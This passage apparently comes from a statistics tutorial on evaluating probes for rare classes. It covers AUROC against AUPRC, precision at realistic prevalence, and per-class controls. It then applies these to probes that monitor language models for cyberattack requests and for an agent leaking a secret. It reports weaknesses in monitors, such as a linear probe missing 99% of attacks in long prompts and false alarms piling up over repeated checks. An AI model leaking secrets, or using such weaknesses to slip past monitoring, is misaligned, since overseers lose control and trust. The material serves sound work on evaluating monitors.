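For example, the simulated probe with a threshold of 0 had a balanced accuracy of 84%, but only 5% of its alarms were correct. De Alvis and Seneviratne also describe the harmonic mean of the recalls, which gives more weight to the worst class. For the blood cells in the opening example, it is 0.42, compared with a balanced accuracy of 0.67. The harmonic mean still doesn't show which class has the low recall, and it doesn't account for false alarms.

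The choice between AUROC and AUPRC is disputed. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) with showing that scores based on precision depend on prevalence while those based on the ROC curve don't. McDermott and colleagues, who deny that this makes AUPRC better for rare classes, show that if $t$ is the score of a random positive example and $\mathrm{FPR}(t)$ is the share of negatives that score higher, then

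$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FPR}(t)], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right].$$

AUPRC gives extra weight to false positives near the top of the ranking because precision's denominator is small there. Suppose a probe ranks ten examples and places the two rare ones second and ninth. Moving either of them up one place raises AUROC from 0.50 to 0.56. Average precision rises from 0.36 to 0.61 if the second-place example moves up, but only to 0.375 if the ninth-place one does.

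This weighting can disadvantage some groups. In one simulation by McDermott and colleagues, positives made up 5% of one group and 1% of another. Repeatedly choosing the model version with the best AUPRC made the ranking worse within the 1% group, while choosing by AUROC improved it in both. Tests on real data gave mixed results when the groups had similar prevalence, but mostly agreed with the theory when prevalence differed widely.

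AUROC is better than the area under the precision-recall curve for comparing features across datasets with different class shares. For a particular use, recall and precision at the threshold one would use are more informative than either area. In an exploratory test by Gao, changing the training objective lowered a probe's AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at a threshold meant to allow 10% false positives, recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%.

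### Calculate precision for the real prevalence

A probe with recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$ correctly flags a share $\pi r$ of all examples and wrongly flags a share $(1-\pi)f$. Therefore

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} .$$

For a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the results per 100,000 examples are:

| Prevalence | Rare examples found | False alarms | Precision |
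|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |

Every row shows the same probe with the same AUROC. At a prevalence of 0.1%, perfect recall would raise precision only to 9%, but reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

Showing that the false-positive rate is that low takes a lot of data. If a test on 300 negatives produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be 1%, which would give a precision of 8%. Prevalence is often uncertain too. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends stating the assumed prevalence and reporting precision over a plausible range of prevalences.

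### Probes for rare behaviour in language models

Probes that monitor language models have to meet this standard, since the behaviour they look for is usually rare. Kramár and colleagues tested ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table uses their error rates on short prompts, with ordinary coding requests as the negatives. I calculated the precision figures from the formula, using assumed prevalences.

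| Detector | Recall | False positives | Precision at 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on averaged features | 86% | 1.05% | 45% | 8% | 0.8% |
| Attention probe over short windows of text | 91% | 0.7% | 57% | 12% | 1.3% |
| Probe designed by automated search | 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 47% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge | 91% | 0.3% | 75% | 23% | 3% |

Recall differs by only five points, but precision at a prevalence of 0.1% differs by a factor of six. Rounding also matters, because a reported rate of 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, which gives a precision of 38% to 64%.

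These figures also depend on the type of prompt. The linear probe missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, compared with 14% in short ones, and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

False alarms accumulate when a probe checks the same agent repeatedly. If each of $n$ independent checks has a false-positive rate $f$, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-(1-f)^n$, which is 40% for ten checks at 5%. In Raghav's test, episodes without a leak had a median of 23 checks, for which the formula gives 69%. The actual figure was 59%, because false alarms tended to occur in the same episodes.

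Low precision may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second check. Kramár and colleagues found that sending the 8% of prompts where a probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Gemini alone, although the uncertainty was large. Raghav found no gain from requiring agreement between the probe and a second detector that read the same conversation. The second detector missed most leaks at thresholds strict enough to halt few harmless episodes.

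### Run controls for each class

A control can look reassuring on average and still fail for a rare class, so one should report its recall and precision for every class. Three are particularly useful:

- **The same probe on an untrained copy of the model**, with its own search for the best penalty, shows what training contributed.
- **A classifier on the raw inputs**, such as word counts or gene activity, shows whether the model's features are needed at all. It should have the same labelled examples as the probe.
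- **The same probe trained on shuffled labels** gives the chance level for the whole procedure. If it does better than chance on new examples, something is wrong, such as duplicates shared between the training and test sets. Unlike the repeated random labels used to measure selectivity, these labels leave nothing that the probe could memorize and reuse.

Chance recall depends on how often the probe predicts the class. A classifier that labels a random 5% of cells as rare will find about 5% of the rare ones, so comparisons of recall should use the same false-positive rate.

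Because the probe and the control use the same test examples, their results can be compared example by example. For instance, if the probe finds 25 of 34 rare cells and the control finds 17, the p-value depends on how much the two sets of cells overlap. If the probe alone found nine cells and the control alone found one, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.02. If the probe alone found 17 and the control alone found nine, the p-value is 0.17, even though the recalls are the same.

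### A worked report for one rare class

Raghav's main test on the language model Qwen3-32B provides most of what a per-class report needs. The rare class consists of calls that leak the secret. The interval for precision and the figures for 0.1% prevalence are calculated from the published counts.

| Item | Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | 38 leaks in 1,825 calls (2.1%), from 89 new episodes | Results apply to new episodes of the same five scenarios |
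| Recall | 31 of 38, or 82% (67–91%) | The probe catches most leaks of this kind |
| False-positive rate | 98 of 1,787, or 5.5% | The threshold is too loose for halting an agent at every alarm |
| Precision | 31 of 129, or 24% (17–32%) | About three in four alarms are false at this prevalence |
| Precision if 0.1% of calls leaked | 1.5% | Nearly all alarms would be false |
| Recall by scenario | From 5 of 7 to 5 of 5 | There are too few leaks to rank the scenarios |
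| AUROC | 0.98 (0.94–1.00) | The probe ranks leaks well above other calls in the same scenario and round |
| AUROC of a word-count classifier | 0.96, lower by 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.05) | The test doesn't show that the model's features are better than the text |

The intervals for recall and precision treat calls as independent, so they are probably somewhat too narrow.

The results support describing the probe as a detector of disclosures that are about to happen, not of rule-breaking. Raghav also ran episodes in which the agent was allowed to share the secret. When the agent shared it immediately after reading it, the probe flagged 97% of permitted disclosures and 98% of forbidden ones. At other times, it flagged 33% of permitted disclosures and 61% of forbidden ones, but nobody had needed to press the agent for the permitted ones, so the difference may reflect pressure instead of the rule. An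 operator who allows some disclosures would have to count alarms on those as false too.
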